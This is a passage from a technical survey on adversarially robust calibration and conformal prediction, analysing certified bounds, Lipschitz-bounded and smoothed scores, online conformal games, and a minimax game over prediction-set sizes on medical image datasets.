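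The "certified" bound may not always hold. Fillioux and colleagues estimate the steepest rate at which the confidence changes from the gradient at the clean input, but the confidence may change faster elsewhere in the ball. Their allowance for the number of examples covers chance differences in accuracy, but not the errors an attacker causes by changing predicted labels. An attack that made every correct prediction in a bin wrong could therefore violate the bound.

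*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) certifies accuracy and aims for calibration on clean data. Its networks have a fixed limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the raw outputs can change with the input. A large L tends to make a network overconfident, and a small L tends to make it underconfident. After each round of training, the method finds the number T such that dividing the raw outputs by T would calibrate them on held-out data, then replaces L with L/T. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

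| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Clean calibration error | Accuracy under AutoAttack (L₂, ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% |
| LiST, set for more robustness | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% |

The PGD-trained network was overconfident, unlike the adversarially trained ImageNet network above, so adversarial training can raise or lower confidence on clean inputs. LiST removes almost all of this calibration error but loses much of the accuracy under attack.

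A limit on L also restricts how far an attacker can move the confidence, but the restriction is too loose to be useful here. With L = 35, a perturbation of L₂ length 36/255 can change the difference between two raw outputs by up to √2 × 35 × 36/255, or about 7, which could change the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 1,000. For the same perturbation length, LiST certifies that 34.5% of test images keep their correct label.

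## Prediction sets that keep their coverage under attack

Prediction sets are easier to protect than calibration. A defender who knows how far an attacker can move the nonconformity scores can preserve coverage by raising the threshold, which makes the sets larger. The necessary increase depends on what else the defender knows about the attack.

### How an attack breaks exchangeability

An attacker who raises the score of a new input's true label pushes that score towards the top of the ranking. The calibration scores don't change, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, the threshold was 0.62 for a target of 80%. Suppose an attack raises the true label's score by 0.2 on every input. The label then stays in the set only if its clean score was at most 0.42. Only six of the nine calibration scores are that low, so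 coverage falls to roughly 60–70%.

Losses of this size also occur in real models. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) puts language models under pressure from peers who unanimously give a wrong answer. With a coverage target of 90% and a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen, about 72% for Llama and about 74% for Mistral, but stayed near 90% for Gemma. The pressure lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.75 for Qwen but by only 0.15 for Gemma.

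The defender wants a guarantee that survives such changes:

P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α for every choice of X̃ in B(X, ε).

Here X̃ is the perturbed input and C(X̃) is the set the defender reports for it. Every defence in the game over set size must meet this constraint.

### Calibrating on attacked data

The easiest case is an attack that the defender knows exactly, a fixed rule g that turns a labelled example (x, y) into a perturbed input g(x, y). The defender applies g to every calibration example, recomputes the scores and finds the threshold as usual. Since the same rule has changed all the examples, they are still exchangeable and the counting argument still works.

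Luo and colleagues tried this on three collections of medical images with the FGSM, PGD, SPSA and CW attacks. Coverage fell more than two points below 90% in only one combination of dataset, network and score. How much the sets grew depended on the network. On OrganAMNIST, a collection of abdominal CT scans in eleven categories, PGD raised the average set size of an undefended network from 1.27 to 8.90 labels. For a network trained against PGD, the average rose only from 1.24 to 1.43. These figures use a common score called APS, which adds up the probabilities of all labels that the model ranks above the one in question, plus a random share of that label's own probability.

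The defender may know the kind of attack but not its strength. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a defender who calibrates on attacks of strength ε_cal and then faces attacks of strength ε_test. For small attacks, the idea behind their result is roughly

coverage ≈ 1 − α − (ε_test − ε_cal) · G · h,

where G is the rate at which the true label's score rises with the strength of the attack, and h is the density of the scores near the threshold.

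Suppose G = 5, h = 0.6 and the target coverage is 90%. If the defender calibrates at strength 0.01 and the attacker uses 0.02, coverage drops to 87%. If nobody attacks, it rises to 93%. A defender who accepts coverage from 87% to 93% is therefore safe for attack strengths from 0 to 0.02. Calibrating at 0.02 instead moves this range to 0.01–0.03 but doesn't widen it. Only a less sensitive network or a larger tolerance would widen it.

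Qian and Xing count excess coverage as an error too, because it means the prediction sets are larger than necessary. A defender who cares only about the guarantee should calibrate at the greatest strength the attacker might use. Even then, the attacker could use a different method. Qian and Xing used FGSM for both calibration and testing, but an attacker who runs PGD with the same ε can usually raise the scores further.

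### The largest threshold over a list of attacks

Luo and colleagues next suppose that the attack comes from a known list g_1, …, g_m, but that the defender doesn't know which one it will be. The defender attacks the calibration data with each g_j in turn, finds the threshold q_j for each, and uses the largest, q = max_j q_j. Their theorem concerns any attack g_j on the list. If the calibration and test examples are exchangeable before the attack, then

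P( s(g_j(X, Y), Y) ≤ q ) ≥ 1 − α.

Under any attack g_j on the list, the true label's score is at most q_j with probability at least 1 − α, by the argument for a known attack. Every label that passes the threshold q_j also passes q, because q is never smaller than q_j. The prediction set with threshold q therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whichever attack on the list is used.

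The statement requires only that at most a share α of the calibration scores exceed q_j, which is too weak to guarantee coverage of 1 − α. With ten calibration scores and α = 0.2, the eighth smallest score meets this condition, but the new score falls at or below it with probability 8/11, or 73%, which is less than the required 80%. The paper's algorithm uses the correct rule, which here picks the ninth smallest. The difference is negligible with thousands of calibration examples.

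The theorem also covers an attacker who draws an attack at random without looking at the input, because the coverage is then an average of the coverages under the individual attacks, which are all at least 1 − α. It doesn't cover an attacker who looks at each input and picks the attack that works best on it. Suppose the list has five attacks and every true label has a clean score of 0.3. Each attack raises the score to 0.9 for a different 9% of inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Under any one attack, 91% of the scores are still 0.3, so with enough calibration data the largest of the five thresholds is 0.3. An attacker limited to one attack then removes the true label from 9% of the sets, while an attacker who chooses separately for each input removes it from 45%.

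In general, the attacker succeeds on an input if at least one attack does, so

P(true label missed) ≤ Σ_j P(true label missed under g_j) ≤ mα.

In *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Bao and colleagues (2026) claim valid coverage "against an optimal adversary operating within the defined attack space". With the largest threshold, this is true if the attacker must use one attack, or one random mix of attacks, for all inputs. It can fail if the attacker may choose among the listed attacks separately for each input. With five attacks and α = 0.1, the prediction sets may then miss up to half of the true labels.

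The defender can repair this by taking the maximum earlier. For each calibration example, let

S_i = max_j s(g_j(x_i, y_i), y_i)

be its highest score under any listed attack, and find the threshold from S_1, …, S_n. Whichever attack the attacker picks for the new input, its true label's score is at most the corresponding maximum for that input. The n + 1 maxima are exchangeable, so the coverage is at least 1 − α.

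The repair needs no extra attacks, because the defender has already computed all the scores, but it can only raise the threshold. In the example, 45% of the S_i are 0.9, so the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.9. If the score is one minus the label's probability, a label now needs a probability of only 0.1 to enter the set, down from 0.7.

### Measured coverage below the target

Luo and colleagues measured coverage far below 90% in some cases with the largest threshold, although the attacker used a single listed attack throughout. Besides APS, they tested a version of RSCP, which averages the scores over copies of the image with random noise, and a version of VRCP-I, which takes the lowest score among several perturbed copies. PathMNIST contains images of colon tissue in nine categories, and TissueMNIST contains images of kidney cells. The table compares the two ways of calibrating for the same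 network and the same attack on the test images.

| Dataset, network and test attack | Score | Attack known: coverage, set size | Attack from a list: coverage, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST, undefended, FGSM | APS | 89.9%, 8.08 | 97.1%, 9.58 |
| OrganAMNIST, PGD-trained, FGSM | VRCP-I | 90.2%, 1.25 | 83.9%, 1.22 |
| PathMNIST, undefended, PGD | RSCP | 89.4%, 6.28 | 56.3%, 4.08 |
| TissueMNIST, SPSA-trained, FGSM | VRCP-I | 89.5%, 5.19 | 70.7%, 5.08 |

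As the theorem predicts, the first row has a higher threshold, larger sets and more coverage. The other three rows can't be due to chance, since the reported standard deviations are at most 1.3 points. The small number of perturbed copies, which Luo and colleagues blame for the unstable coverage of VRCP-I, can't be the whole explanation. The threshold for the list is at least as high as the one for the known attack, so the sets should be at least as large, but in all three rows they are smaller. Something other than the threshold must have changed between the two experiments, perhaps the way the calibration images were scored.

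Another possible cause is which network the attacker targets. Luo and colleagues describe one algorithm that computes the calibration perturbations against the defended network and another that uses the undefended one. If the calibration attacks were stronger than the test attacks, that could explain why RSCP reached 100% coverage for some defended networks on PathMNIST, with sets of up to 8.94 of the nine labels. It can't explain the 56.3%, because that row uses the undefended network.

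These failures are consistent with the theorem, but they show that a defender should measure coverage before comparing set sizes, because leaving out true labels makes the sets smaller. Luo and colleagues excluded VRCP-I and a related method from their game experiments because the two methods had unstable coverage, but kept RSCP, which had the lowest coverage of all.

### Bounds for every perturbation in the ball

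No list protects against an attack that isn't on it. To cover every perturbation in the ε-ball, the defender needs a limit on how far any of them can move a score. Following Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, call s̲ a conservative score if

s̲(x, y) ≤ inf_(x′ ∈ B(x, ε)) s(x′, y).

The defender calibrates on clean data as usual and puts every label with s̲(x̃, y) ≤ q into the set for the perturbed input x̃. If x̃ is within ε of the clean input x, then x is also within ε of x̃, so s̲(x̃, y) is at most s(x, y). Every label in the ordinary set for x is therefore also in the new set for x̃, even if the attacker chooses a different perturbation for every input and knows the calibration data.

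Suppose no perturbation in the ball can change a label's probability by more than 0.1. In the nine-score example, the defender then lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set from 0.38 to 0.28. The attack in that example pushed the true label out of the set by lowering its probability from 0.40 to 0.35, but with the new threshold the label stays in. However, an image with probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) now gets two labels instead of one, even if nobody attacks.

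The defender can also make the allowance during calibration. The defender finds an upper bound on the true label's score over the whole ball for each calibration example, and computes the threshold from these bounds. Test inputs keep their ordinary scores. This is the same repair as for a list of attacks, but applied to the whole ball. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute the bounds.

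**Smoothing.** Noise can make any score change slowly. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, introduced a method called RSCP, which averages a score between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise Δ with standard deviation σ:

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( E_Δ[ s(x + Δ, y) ] ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A perturbation of L₂ length ε changes s̃ by at most ε/σ, so s̃ − ε/σ is a conservative score. With σ = 2ε, the allowance ε/σ is 0.5. A threshold of 0.62 on the average score corresponds to s̃ = 0.31. Adding the allowance raises this to 0.81, which corresponds to an average score of 0.79. A label therefore enters the set if its average probability under noise is at least 0.21, compared with 0.38 without the allowance. More noise shrinks the allowance but also makes the images harder to classify.

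A computer can only estimate the average over the noise from a finite sample, and RSCP made no correction for the error. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, corrected this in a method called RSCP+. As Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe it, RSCP+ uses the 1 − α + 2β quantile of the calibration scores, where β is a small probability of error, and raises the threshold by

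√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

for N noise samples, before adding the allowance for the attack. It also lowers the scores of the test inputs. With β = 0.001, the extra term is 0.12 for 256 samples and 0.02 for 10,000.

These corrections can enlarge the prediction sets until they contain every label, as happened with every RSCP+ set in Jeary and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Yan and colleagues also transform the scores after training to make the sets smaller, but in the same tests the results varied greatly with the data used to fit the transformation, and many sets still contained every label.

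Later methods need fewer samples. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that methods usually need about 10,000 samples per input. Its own method records only whether each noisy score is above or below a cut-off, and produces smaller sets with 150 samples on CIFAR-10. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a method that needs only one noisy copy of each input, because it certifies the whole conformal procedure instead of each score.

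One noisy copy of each input can be enough to guarantee coverage under attack. Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise once to every calibration and test input and applies ordinary conformal prediction. For a given input, the chance that the set contains the true label is an average over the noise, so an attack can lower it from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). This function is convex in p, so the same bound holds for the coverage averaged over all inputs. With σ = 2ε, a defender who wants 90% coverage under attack has to calibrate for Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 96.3%.

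Jeary and colleagues compute the bounds directly from the network with a verifier, which starts with the range of inputs in the ball and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain the outputs. If the score is one minus the label's probability, the highest possible probability gives the conservative score. VRCP-I computes this bound for every label of every test input. VRCP-C instead uses the lowest possible probability of the true label for each calibration example, so it requires no verification at test time. Luo and colleagues' version of VRCP-I samples a few perturbations instead of verifying the whole ball. The lowest sampled score may be above the true minimum, so this version doesn't have the same guarantee.

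Both methods work for any distance measure that the verifier supports, while smoothing with Gaussian noise covers only the L₂ distance. In the tests that defeated RSCP+, both kept coverage above 90% with much smaller sets, and VRCP-I's sets were slightly smaller than VRCP-C's. But the perturbations were tiny, with an L₂ length of at most 0.03, which is about the same as changing one colour value of one pixel by eight steps out of 255. Tests of accuracy under attack often use an L₂ length of 0.5. Verification is also slow, taking 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network. At 7.2 seconds each, VRCP-C would need nine hours to verify the 4,500 calibration images, although it would only have to do this once.

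**Lipschitz-bounded networks.** According to Massena and colleagues, the cost of verification grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and smoothing multiplies the memory needed at test time by the number of samples. They avoid both by building the limit into the network. If a score can change by at most L times the distance that the input moves, then

s̲(x, y) = s(x, y) − Lε

is a conservative score, and computing it takes one subtraction. In their experiments, which extend to ImageNet, this took hardly longer than ordinary conformal prediction and gave smaller sets than the earlier methods. The price is partly hidden in the network, because a strict limit on L usually costs some accuracy, and less accurate networks need larger sets.

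Massena and colleagues also show how a defender who prefers to keep the small sets can measure how far an attack could lower their coverage. The true label y is certain to stay in the set under every attack if s̄(x, y) ≤ q, where s̄(x, y) is the highest score in the ball. The share of fresh labelled examples that meet this condition estimates the lowest coverage an attacker could cause, and correcting for the sample size gives a guarantee that holds for all values of ε at once. The examples have to be fresh because the calibration scores were already used to set q. Massena and colleagues found that an earlier guarantee of this kind, by Gendler and colleagues, had overlooked this requirement.

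In some applications, the defender can compute the score from only the features that the attacker can't change. An attack then leaves every score as it was, so the ordinary guarantee holds exactly and no bound is necessary. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this to detecting attacks on computer networks, where the attacker controls only some features of the traffic. The defender gives up the information the other features carry about the label, so the sets may be larger. The researchers also have to identify the safe features from data, since nobody has published a complete account of how the features depend on each other. This approach doesn't help with images if the attacker can alter every pixel.

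### An attacker who controls the whole data stream

All these guarantees assume that the clean data are exchangeable and that the attacker can only move each input a little. In adaptive conformal inference, a method due to Gibbs and Candès, the defender makes predictions one at a time and learns the true outcome after each. The attacker may choose every outcome freely. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) treats this as a repeated game.

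The outcome is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the defender reports an interval around a forecast whose error is always less than a known limit B. In each round, the defender picks a level between 0 and 1. Level 0 gives the widest interval, of length 2B, which always contains the outcome, and level 1 gives the empty interval. Any level in between gives the ordinary conformal interval for that miss rate. The attacker's choice matters only through the rank of the outcome's score among the calibration scores, so both players have finitely many options. Exchangeable data correspond to an attacker who picks this rank uniformly at random.

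The payoff in each round is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the interval misses and 0 if it hits, and the second is the interval's length. Von Neumann's theorem applies to payoffs that are single numbers, but in 1956 David Blackwell proved a result about the average of vector payoffs over many rounds. A player can force the average towards a closed convex target set, whatever the opponent does, if the player has a reply to every mixed strategy of the opponent whose expected payoff lies in the set. Blackwell called such a set approachable. The player doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy in advance, because the player can use information from earlier rounds instead.

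Suppose the defender must keep the miss rate at or below α, with no limit on interval length. Every attack has a reply that meets this target, because the widest interval never misses. The defender can therefore guarantee the required coverage on average against any attacker. For α = 10%, the simplest way is to ignore the data and report the widest interval in 90% of rounds and the empty one in the other 10%.

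Gibbs and Candès' rule is more sensible. It keeps a running level α_t and updates it after each round by

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a fixed step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

(1/T) Σ_t e_t − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

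The level stays bounded. If it falls below 0, the defender reports the widest interval, which can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the defender reports the empty interval, which must miss, so the level falls. It follows, without any probabilistic assumptions, that the miss rate differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), which is 0.21 percentage points after 10,000 rounds.

The defender can't also guarantee short intervals. Suppose the attacker always picks an outcome that only the widest interval contains. To keep the miss rate at 10%, the defender must report that interval in at least 90% of rounds, so the average length is at least 1.8B. The strategy that ignores the data achieves this minimum.

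Principato and Stoltz's strategy gives shorter intervals when the attacker is more restricted. In each round, the defender forecasts the distribution of the attacker's next choice and picks the highest level that keeps the expected miss rate at or below α. If the data are exchangeable, the average length approaches that of ordinary conformal intervals, although the defender never has to assume exchangeability. An attacker who can only shift the scores of otherwise exchangeable data by a limited amount is an intermediate case, and the intervals need only be long enough for the worst of those shifts.

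The average miss rate is a poor guide to any particular round, and the attacker can exploit this. Suppose the level in Gibbs and Candès' rule starts at 0.1. The attacker first makes the outcomes match the forecasts so well that even very short intervals contain them. After 180 hits, the level has risen to 1. The attacker can then cause 22 misses in a row before the rule returns to intervals wide enough to stop them. The miss rate over the 202 rounds is 10.9%, close to the target, but the attacker can time the misses to do the most harm.

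Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, meet the same difficulty when they use prediction sets to choose actions, such as whether to cut electricity use before a possible price spike. The gap between the sets' miss rate and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/T on every data stream, but they can't infer from this how likely the current round's set is to miss the outcome. They therefore estimate that probability separately and correct the estimate with past outcomes. On four forecasting problems, this led to lower average losses than the methods they compared it with, though no attacker chose the data.

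## The prediction-set-size game and how it is solved

Once a defender has secured coverage, the attacker and defender compete over the size of the prediction sets. Luo and colleagues write this game as a table in which each row is a classifier, each column is an attack, and each entry is the average number of labels in the prediction set. Before the game starts, they give every classifier a threshold meant to keep its coverage at 90% under all the listed attacks, so the defender can't win by leaving out true labels. In five of their six games on medical images, the defender's best strategy is a single classifier. In the sixth, choosing randomly between two classifiers shrinks the average set by about a twentieth of a label.

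### From images to a payoff matrix

The images come from PathMNIST (colon tissue, nine labels), OrganAMNIST (abdominal organs, eleven labels) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells, eight labels). Half of each collection trains the classifiers and a tenth is for validation. Luo and colleagues divide the rest into a calibration set (25%), an evaluation set (25%) and a test set (50%), and then proceed as follows:

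1. Train a network on clean images, the undefended model. Perturb the training images with FGSM, PGD and SPSA, always attacking the undefended model, and train one further network on each perturbed collection.
2. Perturb the calibration images in the same way. For each classifier, compute the conformal threshold under every attack and keep the highest.
3. Perturb the evaluation images and record each classifier's average set size under every attack. These averages are the payoff matrix.
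4. Solve the game for the defender's probabilities.
5. For each test image, draw a classifier with these probabilities and report its prediction set.

The payoffs are computed on a separate evaluation set, not on the images used to set the thresholds. The test images are not used to choose the strategy, so they can show whether it works on new data.

In the first version of the preprint, from 2024, the matrix had three columns, one for each attack. The revised version adds a column for the CW attack and one for clean images, since an attacker may also choose to do nothing. The matrix has six rows, four for the individual networks and two for classifiers that combine their outputs. The maximum classifier gives each label the highest output any of the networks gives it, and the minimum classifier gives it the lowest.

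Suppose two networks give three labels the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The maxima for each label are (0.7, 0.6, 0.1), which become (0.50, 0.43, 0.07) when rescaled to add up to one. The minima are (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which become (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). The maximum classifier keeps both plausible labels well ahead of the third, which neither network favours. The maximum and minimum classifiers resemble the "either" and "both" classifiers that replaced a lottery in the earlier game over single labels, and they give the defender a way to combine networks without randomising.

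### The linear program

Let P_kj be the average set size of classifier k under attack j, and let p_k be the probability that the defender uses classifier k. The defender solves

minimise v

subject to Σ_k p_k P_kj ≤ v for every attack j, Σ_k p_k = 1, and p_k ≥ 0 for every k.

The number v is an upper bound on the expected set size. Each attack adds one constraint, and minimizing v under these constraints gives the smallest worst-case expected size. The problem is linear in v and the p_k, so it is a linear program, which existing software can solve quickly and reliably. With six classifiers and five attacks, it has seven unknowns, v and the six p_k.

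The attacker solves a matching problem, with q_j for the probability of attack j:

maximise w

subject to Σ_j q_j P_kj ≥ w for every classifier k, Σ_j q_j = 1, and q_j ≥ 0 for every j.

If p and v satisfy the defender's constraints and q and w satisfy the attacker's, then

w ≤ Σ_k Σ_j p_k P_kj q_j ≤ v,

because the middle term is an average of numbers that are all at least w and also an average of numbers that are all at most v. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that the best w equals the best v, which is von Neumann's theorem again. This makes a solution easy to check. If someone proposes a strategy for each player and the two guarantees come out equal, both strategies are optimal, however the person found them.

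Luo and colleagues use another method, support enumeration, from the Python game theory library Nashpy. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of options it uses with positive probability. The program tries a support for each player, then solves for defender probabilities that make all attacks in the attacker's support equally good, and for attacker probabilities that do the same for the classifiers in the defender's support. It keeps the result if no probability is negative and no option outside the supports would do better.

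Unless the matrix contains ties, the two supports have the same size, so a six-by-five game has at most 461 pairs of supports to try. A twenty-by-twenty game has about 138 billion, although its linear program is still small. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses linear programming for a similar table of published attacks and defences, with the loss as the payoff. According to the paper, this takes polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

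### The one game with a mixed equilibrium

The mixed equilibrium arises on PathMNIST with RSCP, the score that Gendler and colleagues smooth with Gaussian noise. These are the average set sizes on the evaluation images, out of nine labels:

| Classifier | Clean | CW | FGSM | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.05 | 6.63 | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.39 |
| FGSM-trained | 7.57 | 7.25 | 6.89 | 6.91 | 6.93 |
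| PGD-trained | 6.91 | 7.56 | 7.56 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| SPSA-trained | 8.84 | 8.26 | 7.86 | 7.87 | 7.90 |
| Maximum | 8.70 | 8.03 | 7.67 | 7.65 | 7.70 |
| Minimum | 8.23 | 8.28 | 8.00 | 8.02 | 8.01 |

Luo and colleagues report that both players mix in this game. The probabilities below are a calculation from the rounded figures in the table.

The undefended model has smaller sets than four of the other five classifiers in every column, so the defender never needs those four. Only the PGD-trained network beats it anywhere, and only on clean images. Against these two remaining classifiers, CW always does at least as well for the attacker as FGSM, PGD or SPSA, which leaves a game of two rows and two columns:

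| | Clean | CW |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.05 | 6.63 |
| PGD-trained | 6.91 | 7.56 |

If the defender uses the undefended model with probability p, the expected set size is 6.91 + 0.14p on clean images and 7.56 − 0.93p under CW. These are equal at p = 0.65/1.07, so the defender uses the undefended model about 61% of the time and the PGD-trained network the other 39%. The value of the game is 7.00 labels. If the attacker uses CW with probability q, the expected set size is 7.05 − 0.42q for the undefended model and 6.91 + 0.65q for the PGD-trained network. These are equal at q = 0.14/1.07, so the attacker uses CW about 13% of the time and leaves the images unchanged the other 87%.

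Both guarantees are 7.00, so the solution passes the duality check. Against the attacker's mixture, each of the four discarded classifiers averages more than 7.5 labels. The attacker occasionally uses the CW attack because, if it never perturbed anything, the defender could switch to the PGD-trained network and cut the average to 6.91.

The best single classifier is the undefended model, with a worst-case set size of 7.05 labels. The best mix therefore reduces the set size by only 0.05 labels, or less than 1%. Choosing among all six classifiers with equal probability would be much worse than either strategy, with an average of 7.88 labels on clean images.

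The test images give almost the same matrix. The 61:39 mixture averages 6.99 labels on clean images, 7.00 under CW, and between 6.77 and 6.82 under the other three attacks. Its worst case is therefore 7.00, compared with 7.04 for the undefended model alone. The best mixture for the test matrix uses the undefended model 62% of the time and has a worst case of 6.99, so the strategy found on the evaluation images is nearly optimal for the test images.

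Randomizing reduces the average set size only if the attacker doesn't know which classifier the defender has drawn. An attacker who knows leaves the image clean for the undefended model and perturbs it for the PGD-trained network. The average then rises to 0.61 × 7.05 + 0.39 × 7.56, or about 7.25 labels. The defender would have done better never to use the second network.

A defender who reports sets may gain by randomising, unlike one who reports probabilities, and this game is an example with real networks. The gain is small because the undefended model is nearly the best choice in every column. The second network is better than the undefended model by only 0.14 labels on clean images, where mixing helps, and worse by 0.93 labels under CW.

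### The choice of score and classifier

The table gives the solutions of all six games, again calculated from the published evaluation matrices. Every game uses all five columns except the OrganAMNIST game with APS, which is the three-attack game from the first version. APS scores a label by the total probability ranked above it.

| Dataset | Score | Defender's best strategy | Value | Worst case of the worst classifier |
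|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST (11 labels) | APS | Maximum classifier | 1.35 | 9.55 |
| OrganAMNIST | RSCP | PGD-trained | 1.58 | 9.00 |
| PathMNIST (9 labels) | APS | SPSA-trained | 2.85 | 7.98 |
| PathMNIST | RSCP | 61% undefended, 39% PGD-trained | 7.00 | 8.84 |
| TissueMNIST (8 labels) | APS | Undefended | 5.92 | 6.54 |
| TissueMNIST | RSCP | Undefended | 5.69 | 8.00 |

On PathMNIST, switching from RSCP to APS reduces the game's value from 7.00 to 2.85 labels, about 75 times the reduction from mixing. If the defender could choose the score along with the classifier, the matrix would have twelve rows. The SPSA-trained network with APS would beat every RSCP row in every column, and the defender's best strategy would no longer be mixed.

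Which classifiers the defender can choose from matters almost as much. With APS on PathMNIST, the SPSA-trained network has a worst-case average set size of 2.85, while the undefended model's average rises to 7.98. On OrganAMNIST with APS, the best of the four networks has a worst case of 1.48, and adding the maximum classifier lowers the value of the game to 1.35. This reduction of 0.13 labels is more than twice the reduction from mixing on PathMNIST. Adding the maximum classifier doesn't always help, however. With APS on PathMNIST, its worst case is 2.89, slightly larger than the SPSA-trained network's.

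The same pattern appears in an older game with a different payoff. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019), some mistakes cost more than others, and the attacker tries to maximise the average cost. The payoff table covers four defenders and six attackers. An uncalibrated defender who predicts the most probable label has a worst-case cost of 13.97. Predicting the label with the lowest expected cost instead reduces this to 4.16. The game has a single equilibrium, in which neither side mixes and the defender makes calibrated minimum-cost predictions. The authors warn that the result could change with the costs, the classification problem or the strength of the attacks, and that more complicated games might have mixed equilibria.

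A defender who ignores the image and includes each label with probability 0.9 provides a baseline for judging whether a value is good in absolute terms. That defender has 90% coverage and averages 8.1 labels out of nine, or 7.2 out of eight. The equilibrium on PathMNIST with RSCP averages only 1.1 labels fewer than this baseline, and the SPSA-trained network does worse than the baseline on clean images. On TissueMNIST with RSCP, the PGD-trained network returns all eight labels under three of the attacks. Only the OrganAMNIST sets, with one or two labels out of eleven, would clearly help a doctor, though three labels out of nine may also be useful.

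### The price of planning for the worst case

On TissueMNIST with APS, the minimax choice is the undefended model. Its prediction sets average 5.92 labels under attack, compared with about 6.38 for the maximum classifier, which is the next best choice or close to it. On clean images, however, the undefended model's sets average 4.45 labels, compared with 2.63 for the maximum classifier.

The minimax choice saves about half a label when an attack occurs and costs 1.8 labels when none does. If a share c of the images is clean and the rest are perturbed with FGSM, the undefended model has smaller sets only when

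0.46(1 − c) > 1.82c,

which means that c must be below about 20%. A hospital that expects most of its images to arrive untouched should therefore prefer the maximum classifier, unless it has reason to fear an attacker who perturbs more than four images in five. The zero-sum game can't take such expectations into account, because it assumes an attacker who always makes the most harmful choice.

Comparing set sizes alone also favors the undefended model, because the models differ in coverage. In a separate experiment with the same five conditions, Luo and colleagues measured both size and coverage. Under FGSM, the undefended model covered 90.1% of the true labels with 5.92 labels per set, and the PGD-trained network covered 95.6% with 6.41. When they calibrated the PGD-trained network for FGSM alone, it needed only 5.30 labels per set for 90.3% coverage. The PGD-trained network is therefore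 the better classifier under this attack at equal coverage, but its single threshold must work for all five conditions.

### How the list of attacks changes every column

Adding an attack to this game adds a column to the payoff matrix and can also change the existing entries, which does not happen in an ordinary matrix game. Each classifier's threshold is the highest that any listed attack requires, so a new attack that needs a higher one enlarges the classifier's prediction sets under every other attack too.

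On TissueMNIST, for example, the first version of the preprint considered only the FGSM, PGD and SPSA attacks, and the PGD-trained network had the smallest sets of the four networks. Its largest average set size under any of these attacks was 5.27 labels, compared with 5.93 for the undefended model. In the revised version, the PGD-trained network averages about 6.4 labels under the same attacks, and the undefended model has the smallest sets. Both versions report nearly the same set sizes for the PGD-trained network when it is calibrated for one known attack, so a change in the network itself is unlikely to be the cause.

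With "no attack" added to the list, the PGD-trained network's coverage is 89.9% on clean images and 94–96% under the four attacks. The condition that sets the threshold is the one whose coverage stays at the target, so the clean images must set it. This network learned only from perturbed images and evidently needs a higher threshold for clean ones. Adding "no attack" therefore enlarged its sets under attack by more than one label and changed the winner of the game.

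For an undefended model, by contrast, attacks enlarge the prediction sets for clean images. On PathMNIST with APS, this model's sets for clean images average only 2.19 labels when it is calibrated on clean images. In the game they average 7.98 labels, more than the 6.71 under PGD.

An invented example with five labels shows how a clean image can have a larger prediction set than an attacked one. Suppose attacks have raised the threshold for APS scores to 0.999. On a clean image, the model gives the five labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001. The first four labels enter the set because their probabilities add up to exactly 0.999. Now suppose an attack makes the model give a wrong label a probability of 0.9995. Every other label then has a score of at least 0.9995, which is above the threshold, so the set usually contains only the wrong label.

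This probably also explains why the attacker in the PathMNIST game with RSCP leaves most images clean. The possibility of an attack has already forced the defender to raise the thresholds, so the attacker can cause large sets without perturbing the images. The attacker plays FGSM, PGD and SPSA with probability zero in the equilibrium, but these attacks may still affect its value through the thresholds. A defender who therefore removed them from the calibration list would get a different matrix and might lose coverage.

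### Attacks aimed at the undefended model

All the perturbations in the game target the undefended model, even when the defender uses another classifier. Five of the six rows therefore show prediction-set sizes under attacks made for a different model, and a perturbation made for one network often does less harm to another.

The defended networks also learned from such borrowed perturbations, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses perturbations made against the network being trained. A network can learn to handle borrowed perturbations and still be vulnerable to new ones made against it.

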